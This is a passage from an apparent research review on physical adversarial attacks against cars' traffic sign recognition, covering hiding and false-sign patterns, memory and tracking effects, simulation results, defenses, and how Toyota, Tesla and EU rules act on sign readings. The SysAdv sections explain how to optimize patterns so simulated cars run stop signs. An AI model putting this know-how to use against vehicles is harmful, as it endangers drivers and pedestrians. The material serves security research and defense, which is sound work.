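If the segments are fully dependent instead of independent, a single factor, such as how the printed colors look in that afternoon's light, decides whether the pattern works throughout an approach or not at all. If the rate is f in every band, hiding and appearing then both succeed on a share f of approaches, and the asymmetry disappears. With f = 0.5 and five segments, both succeed on 50% of approaches, whereas under independence hiding succeeds on 3.1% and appearing on 96.9%. Real attacks probably fall between full dependence and independence, so SysHA is likely to be too low and SysAA too high.

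However the segments are correlated, a hiding attack's success rate over whole approaches can't exceed its rate in the worst segment. Suppose each of the six bands is one segment, which at 30 mph means a memorizing time of 0.37 seconds. RP2's success rate is then 0.65% if the segments are independent, and at most 10%, the rate in its worst band, if they aren't. The upper limits for FTE and SIB are 3.1% and 56.6%. The averages of 56.8% for RP2, 47.5% for FTE and 87.1% for SIB are therefore too high for such a car, even if the exact SysHA values are wrong. For an appearing attack, the rate in the best band is a lower limit on whole-approach success, again whatever the correlation.

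Other research on perception errors also suggests that an average detection rate is not enough to predict the outcome. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle but sometimes failed to detect it. The share of runs without a collision rose with the frequency of detection only up to about 75% and then leveled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much greater effect. Missing a moving vehicle differs from missing a sign, and a car with sign memory can tolerate long gaps once it has stored the sign, but in both cases the outcome depends on how the misses are grouped.

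Researchers could avoid most of these assumptions by publishing the detector's output for every frame in order. Anyone could then test each recorded approach against a rule for storing signs, such as six detections in a row or 15 in 20 frames, and count how often the attack succeeded. Several recordings of the same pattern would also show how strongly its results at different distances depend on each other.

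### Memorizing time and speed

The average covers a range of memorizing times, but each car has a fixed memorizing time t. At 30 mph, about 94% of RP2's average comes from memorizing times above half a second. If the formula's assumptions hold, RP2 would fail on nearly every approach against a car that stores signs faster than that.

The lower end of the range, 0.05 seconds, is a single frame at 20 frames a second, and the upper end is the shortest exposure in the memory experiment. Tests with brief signs suggest a value well below one second, although they measured only when the systems reacted. Nassi and colleagues needed 100 ms for a projected speed limit. Accounts differ on the duration for the stop sign in the billboard advertisement. *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) gives nine consecutive frames, or 500 ms, while other accounts give 125 ms and 420 ms.

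If t were as short as 0.1 seconds, a 30 m approach at 30 mph would contain about 22 segments. A hiding attack that worked 95% of the time in each segment would succeed on 32% of approaches, while an appearing attack that worked 5% of the time in each segment would succeed on 68%.

Speed has the same effect on m as memorizing time. Take a hiding attack with a rate of 90% in every band, a range of 30 m and a memorizing time of one second. At 5 mph, the approach has about 13.4 segments and the attack succeeds on 24% of approaches. At 30 mph, it has 2.24 segments and the attack succeeds on 79%. A slow test can make a hiding attack look much less dangerous than it is at road speeds. It can also make an appearing attack look more dangerous. A false sign with a 10% rate in each band would succeed on 76% of approaches at 5 mph but only 21% at 30 mph.

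The trial on four production cars took place at 5 mph. At that speed, even SIB, the strongest of the three hiding attacks on its own surrogate, would have an average SysHA below 4%, compared with about 44% at 25 to 35 mph. The formula therefore predicts failures on the parking roof even for patterns that might work fairly often at normal speed. The 28 failed combinations don't show that the same patterns would fail at 30 mph, at least on cars that remember signs.

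The two successes become more impressive for the same reason. Three successes in three runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. With 13.4 independent segments, even that rate requires a pattern to work about 93% of the time in each segment. If the segments were correlated, a lower rate per segment would be enough.

The calculation accounts for speed only by changing the number of segments, but speed also changes the images. The camera gets sharp pictures at 5 mph, while motion blur at 30 mph can make a sign harder to detect and can remove fine details from a pattern. A careful comparison would need new per-frame rates at each speed.

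### A warning that comes too late

SysHA gives equal weight to every part of the approach. If a car at 30 mph first detects a stop sign from 4 m away, the hiding attack counts as a failure, even though the driver can no longer stop in time. Braking alone takes about 13 m on a dry road, and the driver needs time to react first.

The formula can account for this by leaving out the last part of the approach. The table compares the usual calculation with one that counts only detections at least 15 m from the sign. Both use the published white-box rates, a speed of 30 mph and a memorizing time of one second.

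| Method | SysHA over the full 30 m | SysHA from 30 m to 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 15% | 85% |
| SIB | 70% | nearly 100% |
| FTE | 7% | 19% |

In the full calculation, RP2 and FTE look almost equally harmless. If the calculation leaves out the last 15 m before the sign, RP2 looks strong, because nearly all its failures are in that stretch. FTE changes much less. Fifteen meters is still a generous limit, because a driver who takes one second to react travels another 13 m before braking.

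For speed limits, the full calculation is more appropriate, because a detection in the last few meters can still be useful.

### Published attacks scored again

Wang and colleagues used their formulas to score their rebuilt stop sign attacks again. The transfer scores are averages over six detectors.

| Attack | Test | Average per-frame rate | SysHA or SysAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | White-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
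| SIB, hiding | White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, hiding | White-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2, hiding | Transfer | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB, hiding | Transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE, hiding | Transfer | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| SIB, appearing | White-box | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| SIB, appearing | Transfer | 31.7% | 64.2% |

In the white-box tests, the hiding scores are between about a ninth and a half of the per-frame rates. Wang and colleagues conclude that the earlier attacks may not count as effective on the whole system, even when the attacker knows the detector. That conclusion fits RP2 and FTE better than SIB, because an attack that hides a stop sign on 45% of approaches would be a serious problem. Positive correlation between segments would make the true figure higher.

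RP2 and FTE have lower per-frame rates on detectors they weren't designed for than on their own surrogates, but higher SysHA scores, probably because the scores are averaged across detectors. For example, an attack that always works on one detector and never on the other five averages 17% by either measure, because memory makes no difference when an attack always succeeds or always fails. For RP2, putting the average transfer rate at each distance into the formula gives only about 4%, far below the reported 14.5%. The higher figure must come partly from large differences between detectors, with a few missing the sign at almost every distance. The three methods' average transfer score of 12.6% could therefore mean that one system in eight would miss nearly every stop sign, and not necessarily that each car would miss one in eight.

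That second pattern resembles the results on production cars, where two of the six stop sign patterns always worked on C2 and nothing worked on C1. Wang and colleagues point out that 12.6% is close to the 6.67% success rate in the car trial, and take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason for the failures. But the two numbers could be similar for reasons unrelated to memory. Their SysHA scores apply to stop signs at 25 to 35 mph, while the 6.67% comes from 5 mph and includes speed limit signs. For stop signs alone, the attacks worked in 17% of combinations. One of the two cars also had no lasting memory, and at 5 mph the formula would give a lower score than 12.6%.

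The new scores reverse the per-frame ranking of SIB's two attacks. Its white-box hiding attack looks three times as effective as its appearing attack by per-frame rate (87.1% against 29.1%), but the appearing attack is almost twice as effective by the new scores. It is about five times as effective in the transfer tests (64.2% against 12.4%).

The appearing attack's white-box score is high partly because its success rate varies with distance. If the rate were 29.1% at every distance, SysAA would average about 78% instead of 87.6%. Ma and colleagues found that SIB's appearing pattern started working on YOLO v3, its own surrogate, only from about 15 m away. That is enough to put a false symbol on the dashboard of a car with memory, but it may not be enough to make a car brake.

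The transfer score for the same attack is less certain. In Ma and colleagues' digital scenes, SIB's pattern reached less than 5% on most other detectors. Even a rate of 5% in every band would give a SysAA of only about 11% at 30 mph with a memorizing time of one second, or 20% with half a second. Wang and colleagues measured an average rate of 31.7%, but they used printed patterns, outdoor videos and a partly different set of detectors. Memory can turn a modest rate into a high score, but the score still depends on how well the pattern transfers.

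The formulas also change the value of some improvements in attack design. Wang and colleagues tested Zhao and colleagues' nesting of a short-distance pattern inside a long-distance one, using appearing patterns made with RP2:

| Distance | Without nesting | With nesting |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 86.8% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 64.7% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 66.9% | 88.3% |
| 20–25 m | 19.5% | 25.8% |
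| Average (f_AA) | 67.6% | 82.8% |
| SysAA | 98.2% | 100% |

The average per-frame rate rises by 15 percentage points (a 22% relative increase), but SysAA rises by less than two points because the simpler pattern already succeeded on nearly every approach. Wang and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated appearing attacks may have little practical value.

That conclusion is too broad. These are white-box results, and a design that makes little difference on a known detector could help a lot on one where the simple pattern rarely works. Earlier detection can also matter, even if the false sign would have appeared anyway. Between 10 and 15 m, the pattern worked in every frame with nesting and in about two thirds of frames without it, so nesting would give the car more time to react to the false stop sign.

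Ma and colleagues use the same idea to interpret DiffSign's results. Its stop sign pattern worked in only 47.8% of frames at night, but they argue that memory could raise its success on the whole system to 100%. The formula supports this only if the pattern worked in every frame in at least one band. A steady rate of 47.8% would give a SysAA of about 77% at 30 mph with a memorizing time of one second, and 95% with half a second. The pattern did worst at long distances, so it may well have worked in every frame close up. Their road trial took place on a sunny afternoon, so it didn't test the night-time prediction.

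### What memory means for defenses

The same arithmetic makes hiding attacks easier to defend against than appearing attacks. Wang and colleagues note that a defense against hiding has to restore detection in only one segment, while a defense against appearing has to suppress the false sign in every segment. They leave testing such defenses to future work.

If an approach has three independent segments, keeping an attack's success over the whole approach below 10% requires a defense to reduce the success rate per segment to about 46% for hiding but about 3.5% for appearing. A defense that stops half of the attempts could therefore be quite useful against hiding but nearly useless against appearing.

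The defenses that Ma and colleagues tested against DiffSign left its success rate far above 3.5%. NutNet, the strongest of the three patch-removal methods, reduced it to 44%. If that were the rate per segment, the false sign would still appear on 82% of approaches with three independent segments (1 − 0.56³). The figure would be 93% for SAC, which left a rate of 58%, and over 99% for NAPGuard, which left 83%. By contrast, a hiding attack reduced to 44% per segment would succeed on 8.5% of approaches (0.44³).

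These figures are correct only if each segment is an independent test of the defense. But a filter that recognizes a particular poster at 20 m will probably recognize it at 10 m too. If results were fully correlated across segments, the attack's success rate would stay at 44%. The true rate against a defense like NutNet is therefore probably between 44% and 82%, and even 44% is too high.

Memory also reduces the harm from a defense that sometimes removes genuine signs. If a filter lets through real signs in 70% of segments, a car with three independent segments will still display the sign on 97% of approaches. Some filters that look too aggressive when researchers score them frame by frame could therefore be acceptable. NutNet would still remove too many signs. It left only 4% of genuine detections, so even with three independent segments, the car would display a real sign on only about 12%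 of approaches.

A manufacturer could instead make the car slower to store a sign, which helps against appearing attacks but makes hiding attacks easier. If each attack has a 50% chance of working in each segment, lengthening the memorizing time from 0.5 to 1 second at 30 mph reduces the whole-approach success rate of appearing attacks from 96% to 79% but increases that of hiding attacks from 4% to 21%.

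Requiring detections in two separate segments before displaying a sign has a similar effect. With three independent segments and a 44% attack success rate in each, an appearing attack's overall success would fall from 82% to 41%, while a hiding attack's would rise from 8.5% to 41%. To reduce both risks, the manufacturer has to improve the detector itself or check its reading against another source, such as a map.

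## Simulations that follow the attack through to braking

SysHA and SysAA estimate whether a sign reaches the dashboard, but not whether the car stops. To study braking without risking a crash, researchers connect the driving software to a simulator. In an open-loop test, the detector processes recorded video, so missing a sign in one frame doesn't change the next frame. In a closed-loop simulation, the detector's output passes through planning and control, which determine how the simulated car moves. The simulator then draws the next camera image from the car's new position. A car that brakes for a false sign therefore approaches it more slowly and gets more frames to confirm or drop it.

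### How PASS tests a stop sign

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe an open platform for such tests in *PASS*. They built it because 20 of the 23 attacks on camera-based detection in their survey had been tested only at the model level. PASS connects a driving simulator to a replaceable chain of detection, tracking, planning and control software. Researchers can add an altered sign to the simulated road and measure how often the car crosses the stop line. The first version used the SVL simulator, and later studies used CARLA, an open simulator built on a game engine.

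The results depend largely on the default settings, which Shen and colleagues list. At 20 frames a second, the tracker opens a track after four detections (0.2 seconds) and deletes it after 40 misses (2 seconds), the same times as in Jia and colleagues' example. The planner starts to brake when the car's distance to a tracked sign equals its stopping distance at a comfortable deceleration of 3.4 m/s². If the tracker loses the sign, the car speeds up again.

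Shen and colleagues tested three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and ShapeShifter, at 10 to 30 mph in different light and weather. RP2 and SIB never made the car run the stop sign. ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph, although at 30 mph it hid the sign in every frame within 10 m and in 71% of frames within 30 m.

This is mostly because the car had usually detected the sign from farther away, and its tracker kept the sign through the later misses. At 10 mph, the car travels 9 m during two seconds of misses and needs another 3 m to brake, so an attack that works over roughly the last 12 m can make the tracker delete the sign before braking starts. At 30 mph, the attack would have to work over roughly the last 53 m. Slow driving therefore helped the hiding attack here, whereas SysHA predicts the opposite for a car that never drops a sign it has detected.

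ShapeShifter failed even at 10 mph when the software also took the sign's position from a detailed map. Hu and colleagues also saw the effect of tracking in a contest where teams designed patches to hide a truck from a simulated car. One patch hid the truck in over 60% of frames, but the car still avoided it.

### Hiding attacks at ordinary road speeds

A year later, the group behind the trial on four production cars ran a more detailed simulation. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested five combinations of attack and detector: RP2 on YOLO v2, SIB and FTE on YOLO v3, FTE on YOLO v5, and SIB on Faster R-CNN. Each attack ran on the type of detector it was designed for, which favors the attacker.

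The researchers printed the altered signs at full size, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, so they didn't depend on the simulator to draw the signs realistically. They used the videos to calculate a detection rate for each distance band. The simulator then supplied the true position of a stop sign in every frame, and the software deleted that position from randomly chosen frames to match the measured rate. If an attack worked in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there.

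The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times for each combination. The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, about 45% on average. None of the attacks made the car run the sign at speeds where it reliably stopped for an unaltered one.

The detection rates show why, and they also show that the model-level scores were misleading:

| Distance | Unaltered sign, YOLO v2 | RP2 sign, YOLO v2 | Unaltered sign, YOLO v5 | FTE sign, YOLO v5 |
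|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RP2 had the highest score of the five, 71.2%, but YOLO v2 can't detect even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 m. Averaged over the same nine bands, YOLO v2 misses the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the pattern adds less than five percentage points, all within 10 m. The 2024 paper on production cars gives the same RP2 rates up to 30 m, so the near-perfect hiding it reports beyond 20 m reflects the detector's short range. FTE added more, scoring 41.0% on YOLO v5, compared with 26.0% for an unaltered sign.

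However, FTE's effect came at the wrong distance to prevent the car from stopping. Wang, Luo and colleagues give a braking distance of about 15 m at 30 mph, which implies fairly hard braking at 6 m/s². Between 15 and 20 m, YOLO v5 still detected the FTE sign in nearly every frame, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car reached the last point at which it could stop.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. In a test at 35 mph, the team varied the tracker settings and the braking rate for FTE on YOLO v5. With braking at 6 m/s², the original attack always failed. At 3.4 m/s², it made the car run the sign in up to half of the trials. Stopping from 35 mph at that rate takes 36 m, and at 35 to 40 m the detector found an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames. The car might therefore have passed the line in some of these trials even without an attack, but the team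 didn't include an unaltered sign in the comparison.

### What SysAdv changed

Wang, Luo and colleagues concluded that earlier attacks had focused on the wrong distances, and they proposed a redesign called SysAdv. It keeps the existing attack methods but changes the views of the sign used to optimize the pattern.

The first change concerns the sign's size in the image. For a camera with focal length f, a sign of width L at distance D has an image width of

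s = f·L / D.

As a car approaches a sign, the sign's image doubles in width between 40 and 20 m, then doubles again between 20 and 10 m, in half the driving distance. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the image has width s is therefore proportional to 1/s², so the camera records far more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one. Earlier methods sampled all sizes equally, which gave too much weight to close views. SysAdv samples them in the proportions a moving car's camera would record.

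The second change is that SysAdv optimizes the attack only for distances between the car's braking distance and the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign. Hiding the sign at closer range is unnecessary because the car can no longer stop in time, and hiding it from farther away is unnecessary because the detector would not find it anyway.

With both changes, the simulated car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average:

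| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The original attacks had a rate of 0% in all six cases. Either change alone achieved much less than both together, about 20% for the size sampling and 28% for the limited range. The dashes mark speeds at which the car sometimes ran an unaltered sign.

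FTE on YOLO v5 worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. At 35 mph, the car has to start braking about 20 m from the sign, and the new pattern hid the sign in over 93% of frames beyond that distance. At 25 mph, braking has to start at about 10 m, and the pattern hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m. Reaching the 10% in the table required a further adjustment to the pattern.

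The redesign raised the average per-frame rate of this attack from 41% to 62%, a gain that might look moderate in a model-level study. At 35 mph, the redesign changed the result from no violations to a violation in every run.

The simulation treats each frame as an independent draw, but real misses are not independent. If an attack hides the sign in 93% of frames at random, the chance of 40 misses in a row is only about 5%. If misses and detections came in clusters, the tracker would delete tracks more often but also open them more often. The violation rates are therefore less certain than ten identical runs suggest.

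Some model-level attacks did affect driving without being redesigned. When the team simulated an existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The 0% results for stop signs therefore don't generalize to all attacks on perception.

The 2024 trial on production cars later qualified the paper's conclusion that the published stop sign attacks had no system-level effect, because two patterns worked on C2. That trial used the original methods without the SysAdv changes and measured the cars' displays rather than their braking, so SysAdv's advantage on a production car is still unknown.

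### A false stop sign needs room to work

For appearing attacks, the closest equivalent is Ma and colleagues' test of DiffSign, which used PASS with CARLA. They placed each false stop sign in the simulated scene, ran the car ten times from random starting positions, and counted the runs in which it stopped. The car stopped in all ten runs for DiffSign and in none for SIB or either version of NDD. These results are compatible with a true stopping rate as low as 74% for DiffSign and as high as 26% for each of the others, so the difference is clear despite the small number of runs.

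SIB's 0% seems to contradict its SysAA of 87.6% on its own surrogate detector. But SysAA also counts detections in the last few meters, and to stop at the sign, a car has to accept the detection while there is still room to brake. The distance it needs is

d = v·t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. At 30 mph and without any delay, this gives about 30 m at 3 m/s² and 13 m at 7 m/s². The table uses the two rates from the simulations, again without delay.

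| Speed | Braking at 3.4 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.9 m | 1.7 m |
| 20 mph | 11.8 m | 6.7 m |
| 25 mph | 18.4 m | 10.4 m |
| 30 mph | 26.5 m | 15.0 m |
| 35 mph | 36.0 m | 20.4 m |

Ma and colleagues attribute the zeros to recognition range. YOLO v3 recognized DiffSign from as far as 30 m but SIB only from about 15 m, which is too short to stop in at 30 mph with PASS's default braking rate. If SysAA counted only detections made before the braking point, SIB's score at that speed would be close to zero.

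This explanation works only if the simulated car was driving fast enough. Ma and colleagues say they used PASS's default configuration but don't state the speed, and the platform's stop sign scenarios range from 10 to 30 mph. With braking at 3.4 m/s² and the 0.2 seconds needed to open a track, a car that recognizes a sign at 15 m can stop in time from up to about 21 mph. At 25 or 30 mph, SIB's short range would be enough to explain its failure. At 10 or 15 mph, the car would have had room to stop, so something else would have to explain the zeros, possibly detections too scattered to open a track or poor transfer to the simulated car's detector. The explanation is weaker for the two NDD versions because the paper doesn't show at what distance the detector recognized them.

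Counting only complete stops also hides smaller effects. A car at 30 mph that recognized a false sign at 15 m and braked at 3.4 m/s² would still be doing about 22 mph when it reached the sign. In dense traffic, slowing down that much for no visible reason could cause a collision, but the attack would still count as a failure.

### Shirts with a hidden stop sign

*Dynamic Deception* examined the step from detection to stopping with a different kind of driving software, Simlingo. This driving agent for CARLA uses a language model to describe the scene and turns the description into driving commands. Of the 27 agents the researchers tried, only Simlingo reliably stopped at stop signs and kept driving when there was no sign. They suspect the others learned to ignore stop signs because CARLA's public ranking gives only a small penalty for running one.

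The pattern was a picture of a red camellia, altered so that a detector would classify it as a stop sign. The researchers removed the stop sign from an intersection and replaced it with pedestrians wearing the picture on their shirts. The car never stopped with only one pedestrian, standing or walking, or with two standing pedestrians who each wore half of the picture. When both walked alongside the car, keeping the picture in view, the car stopped in five of ten runs.

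The attacks failed partly because of the picture's size. The car did stop when the researchers enlarged a single pedestrian until the picture was as big as a real stop sign, or when they put the picture on a sign pole. The time the picture spent in view also mattered. The walking pair made the car slow down repeatedly before the intersection, which made a full stop more likely. A test on recorded video would miss this feedback.

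The experiment is weaker evidence that the altered pattern itself has an effect. Two walkers with the unaltered flower stopped the car in three of ten runs, and two with plain shirts stopped it in one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.65 for the difference between the altered pattern's five stops and the unaltered flower's three, which could easily be chance. The difference was much clearer on YOLOv5, the model used to design the pattern, where the altered pattern worked in 32.6% of images and the unaltered flower in 0.7%.

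The study's model-level measure predicted braking poorly. It divided the number of stop sign reports by the number of pedestrian reports. With two walkers, the plain flower scored 25.6 and the altered one 13.9, although the altered one stopped the car more often. An intersection with no pedestrians and no sign scored 15, because the agent often reported a stop sign at intersections anyway.

### End-to-end driving and small physical cars

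Simlingo is one of a growing number of end-to-end systems, in which one trained network goes from camera images to driving decisions without a separate detector and tracker. A brief error may affect such a system more, since no tracker removes it. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two of these systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1.1 km route in CARLA. Their attacks blurred the camera image, added colored stripes to it or inserted ghost objects. The driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by up to 99%. Disturbing only some of the frames also caused severe failures.

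These attacks change the whole camera image, while a printed pattern covers only a small part of it for a few seconds, so the results don't show that a false sign would have a similar effect. They suggest, however, that the protection that tracking gave in PASS may not carry over to cars with end-to-end software.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran five types of attack on two small physical research cars while they followed a road by camera. They cite the failure of the stop sign attacks in the 2023 simulation as a main reason for testing on hardware. Four of their attacks require access to the car's software or network. The fifth, which projects false lane lines onto the floor, made the cars steer well off course without slowing their software.

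None of these tests involved traffic signs, and the cars drove at 1 to 2 m/s. A car braking at 3 m/s² from 2 m/s stops in about 70 cm. A small car at that speed can react in time to almost anything it detects, so it can't reproduce the braking problem that seems to have made SIB's false stop sign fail.

### Simulated software and production software

The main advantage of simulation is that researchers can change one factor at a time. Wang, Luo and colleagues could change the braking rate while keeping the sign, the detector and the speed the same, which is impossible with a rented car. Simulated runs are also safe and cheap to repeat, whereas Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 for a single self-driving research vehicle.

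Simulated images can also be reasonably faithful. Shen and colleagues drove past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 mph and found an average correlation of 0.75 between the detector's confidence on the road and in a simulated drive. Some correlation is expected, because confidence depends on distance in any approach to a sign. The comparison also covered only the detector, not tracking or braking.

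The larger gap is in the software. PASS drops a sign after two seconds of missed detections, but three of the four production cars in the memory experiment kept one for at least a minute. ShapeShifter's success at 10 mph depended on deleting an existing track, so the attack would probably fail on such a car. The SysAdv version of FTE at 35 mph mostly kept the tracker from opening a track, and a longer memory wouldn't necessarily prevent that. A simulation with spatial memorization could test both predictions, but would still need an assumption about how quickly a production car accepts a sign.

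PASS also assumes that the car brakes for every stop sign it tracks, while many production cars only display the sign. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that could narrow this gap by linking CARLA to physical vehicles, including the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y and cars from Xiaomi and XPeng. The short paper reports no attack results.

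## What manuals, rules and road tests show about how cars use a sign reading

Cars on sale may show a sign reading on the display, use it to determine when to sound a warning, or set it as the target speed of the cruise control. The same false reading can therefore be a nuisance in one car and make another accelerate.

### From the display to the accelerator

Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)*, a chapter of its owner's manual, describes a function that displays signs, including speed limits, stop signs and yield signs, and warns the driver. A buzzer sounds if the car goes too far above the displayed limit or drives between two no-entry signs, but Toyota mentions no buzzer for stop signs. If a sticker hides a stop sign from the system, the stop symbol doesn't appear on the display. If the car reads 35 as 85, the display shows 85 and the buzzer doesn't sound for a driver doing 60. The false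 limit may disappear once the car has travelled a certain distance without detecting another sign, or has turned onto another road. RSA as described in the chapter doesn't change the car's speed, but cruise control, a separate function, may still use the reading.

Toyota also lists situations in which RSA may miss a sign or display a wrong one, including dirty or partly hidden signs, objects that resemble signs, and stickers on the back of the vehicle ahead. Toyota says such errors don't indicate a malfunction.

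In a Tesla Model 3, the driver can turn the sign reading into a target speed. According to Tesla's *Speed Assist*, the touchscreen displays the detected limit, and the driver can choose whether a chime sounds when the car exceeds it. With cruise control on, touching the displayed sign changes the set speed to that limit, plus or minus any offset the driver has chosen. If the car misread a sign as 85, a driver who hadn't noticed the mistake could therefore set the wrong speed with one touch. Tesla's *Autopilot Features* describes a setting that makes Autopilot engage at the detected limit instead of the current speed. With this setting on, a driver who engaged Autopilot while the screen showed 85 would get that target speed without confirming the number, much as in McAfee's test of older Teslas.

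New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which shows the driver the speed limit and reacts when the car exceeds it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose between a warning and speed control. Speed control reduces engine power and, in cars and vans, may also use the brakes. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. If the system wrongly read 85 on a 35 mph road, the warning would stay silent at 60 mph and speed control would no longer hold the car at 35. The regulation doesn't require either function to accelerate the car.

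Euro NCAP, the European organization that gives new cars safety ratings, rewards systems that link a car's speed more closely to the signs it reads. Under its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), a speed limiter that uses the detected limit earns five points, and intelligent adaptive cruise control earns eight. Both should adopt a new limit, or offer it to the driver, within five seconds of a change. The manufacturer decides whether the driver has to confirm the new limit. If the new target is above the current speed, the cruise control has to accelerate when traffic allows.

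| Function | Effect of reading 35 as 85 | What the driver must do before the car targets 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Road Sign Assist | 85 displayed, buzzer silent at 60 | RSA sets no target speed |
| Tesla cruise control with Speed Assist | 85 displayed | Touch the displayed sign |
| Tesla Autopilot set to engage at the limit | 85 becomes the target, with any offset | Engage Autopilot |
| EU speed control | Car no longer held at 35 | Function only limits speed |
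| Intelligent cruise control without confirmation | Car accelerates toward 85 | Nothing, if cruise control is already on |

The last row is the most serious because the car would act on the false number by itself unless other software rejected it. Euro NCAP's points give manufacturers a reason to offer this function, although a version that requires the driver to confirm the change earns the same number of points.

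A false low limit can slow a car. Suppose a poster makes a car with EU speed control read 30 km/h on a road with a limit of 90. The system has to intervene within 1.5 seconds and may slow the car at no more than 3 m/s². At that rate, the car would slow from 90 to 30 km/h in about 5.6 seconds and 93 m. The driver could override the system, but a driver following closely might have little warning.

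None of these speed functions responds to a stop sign. Tesla's *About Autopilot* lists a separate feature, Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, which is available only in some markets and configurations. If this feature brakes for the stop signs it detects, as its name suggests, a successful hiding attack could make the car drive past a stop sign without stopping.

### When the camera and the map disagree

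A car can also look up speed limits in a digital map. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of this in the manuals and websites of 12 of the 13 US brands that offer TSR. But Toyota's RSA chapter lists the front camera "and/or" the navigation system as the source, and Tesla's manual lists outdated limits in the map database as a cause of errors. Both brands are among the 13, so at least one of these manuals conflicts with their finding, unless it covers newer equipment than the documents Wang and colleagues checked.

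What a brand says about maps also depends on the document. Toyota's delivery checklist for its 2026 cars mentions only the forward-facing camera for the same function. If one document doesn't mention maps, that is weak evidence that the brand's cars don't use them. The finding may still be right for stop signs, since Toyota mentions navigation data only in connection with speed limits.

The use of maps in Europe is well documented. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* describes speed assistance as relying on cameras and digital maps, and the European Commission considers the most reliable design to be a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps. Wang and colleagues' finding therefore shouldn't be extended to European cars, though their trial on a parking roof didn't depend on it.

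A map protects well against attacks that hide a permanent speed limit sign, because the software can take the limit from the map when the camera misses the sign. At roadworks, the map may still contain the old limit, so hiding a temporary sign could leave a higher limit on the display.

Maps give less protection against false readings. In the recitals, which explain the regulation's aims, the Commission states that a real numerical speed limit sign should always take precedence over other information in the car. The reason is that a car that gave its map priority over its camera would ignore the lower limit at roadworks. But the software can't determine in advance which readings come from real signs, so if it follows this principle strictly, a false reading of 85 also overrides the map.

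Manufacturers probably have some room to be stricter with high readings. In the EU's test with numerical signs, the car drives faster than the number on the sign, so the test mainly checks whether the car detects a limit below its current speed. A car could pass even if it treated a reading of 85 mph as suspect on a road mapped at 35 mph. A false reading of 20 mph on a 50 mph road would be harder to reject, because it could be a real temporary limit.

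In their manuals, neither Toyota nor Tesla explains which source takes priority when the camera and the map give different speed limits, though the manuals describe some results of a conflict. In a Toyota with navigation, the instrument display and the navigation screen may show different limits if the map is out of date. A Tesla may show no limit when its software cannot determine one with certainty. Tesla's *Intelligent Speed Assist*, from a Model 3 manual for several European markets, also describes a symbol for an "assumed" limit.

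### What European tests require

The EU requires two tests before it approves an ISA system, one with individual signs and one on a long drive. For the first test, the testers choose at least three numerical speed limit signs whose positions aren't in the car's map. The car has to display each limit within two seconds after passing the sign, or within 10 m at speeds below 20 km/h.

The requirement applies when the car has had a clear view of the sign for at least one second, which limits how long the software in a car that relies on its camera can wait before accepting a sign. A car that needed two seconds of detections to guard against appearing attacks could fail on a sign it saw for only one second. One second is also the shortest exposure in Wang and colleagues' memory experiment, and the limit suggests that their range of memorizing times, up to one second, is also reasonable for cars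 approved in Europe.

The drive covers 400 km of public roads, at least 15% of it in darkness. Urban roads, other non-motorway roads and motorways each make up at least a quarter of the route. The car has to show the correct limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road, so it can show a wrong limit for up to 40 km and still pass. A hidden sign that left the wrong limit on the display for 1 km would lower the score by a quarter of a percentage point.

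Euro NCAP's drive is longer, covering at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, up from about 100 km until 2025. The car earns two points for showing the correct limit over more than 80% of the distance and two more for handling more than 80% of events correctly, with a 10% tolerance on events. An event is usually a change in the true limit or in the displayed one. For most speeds, the display has to change within two seconds before or after the true limit does. If a false sign changes the display, this rule counts it as an error, even if the display soon returns to the correct limit.

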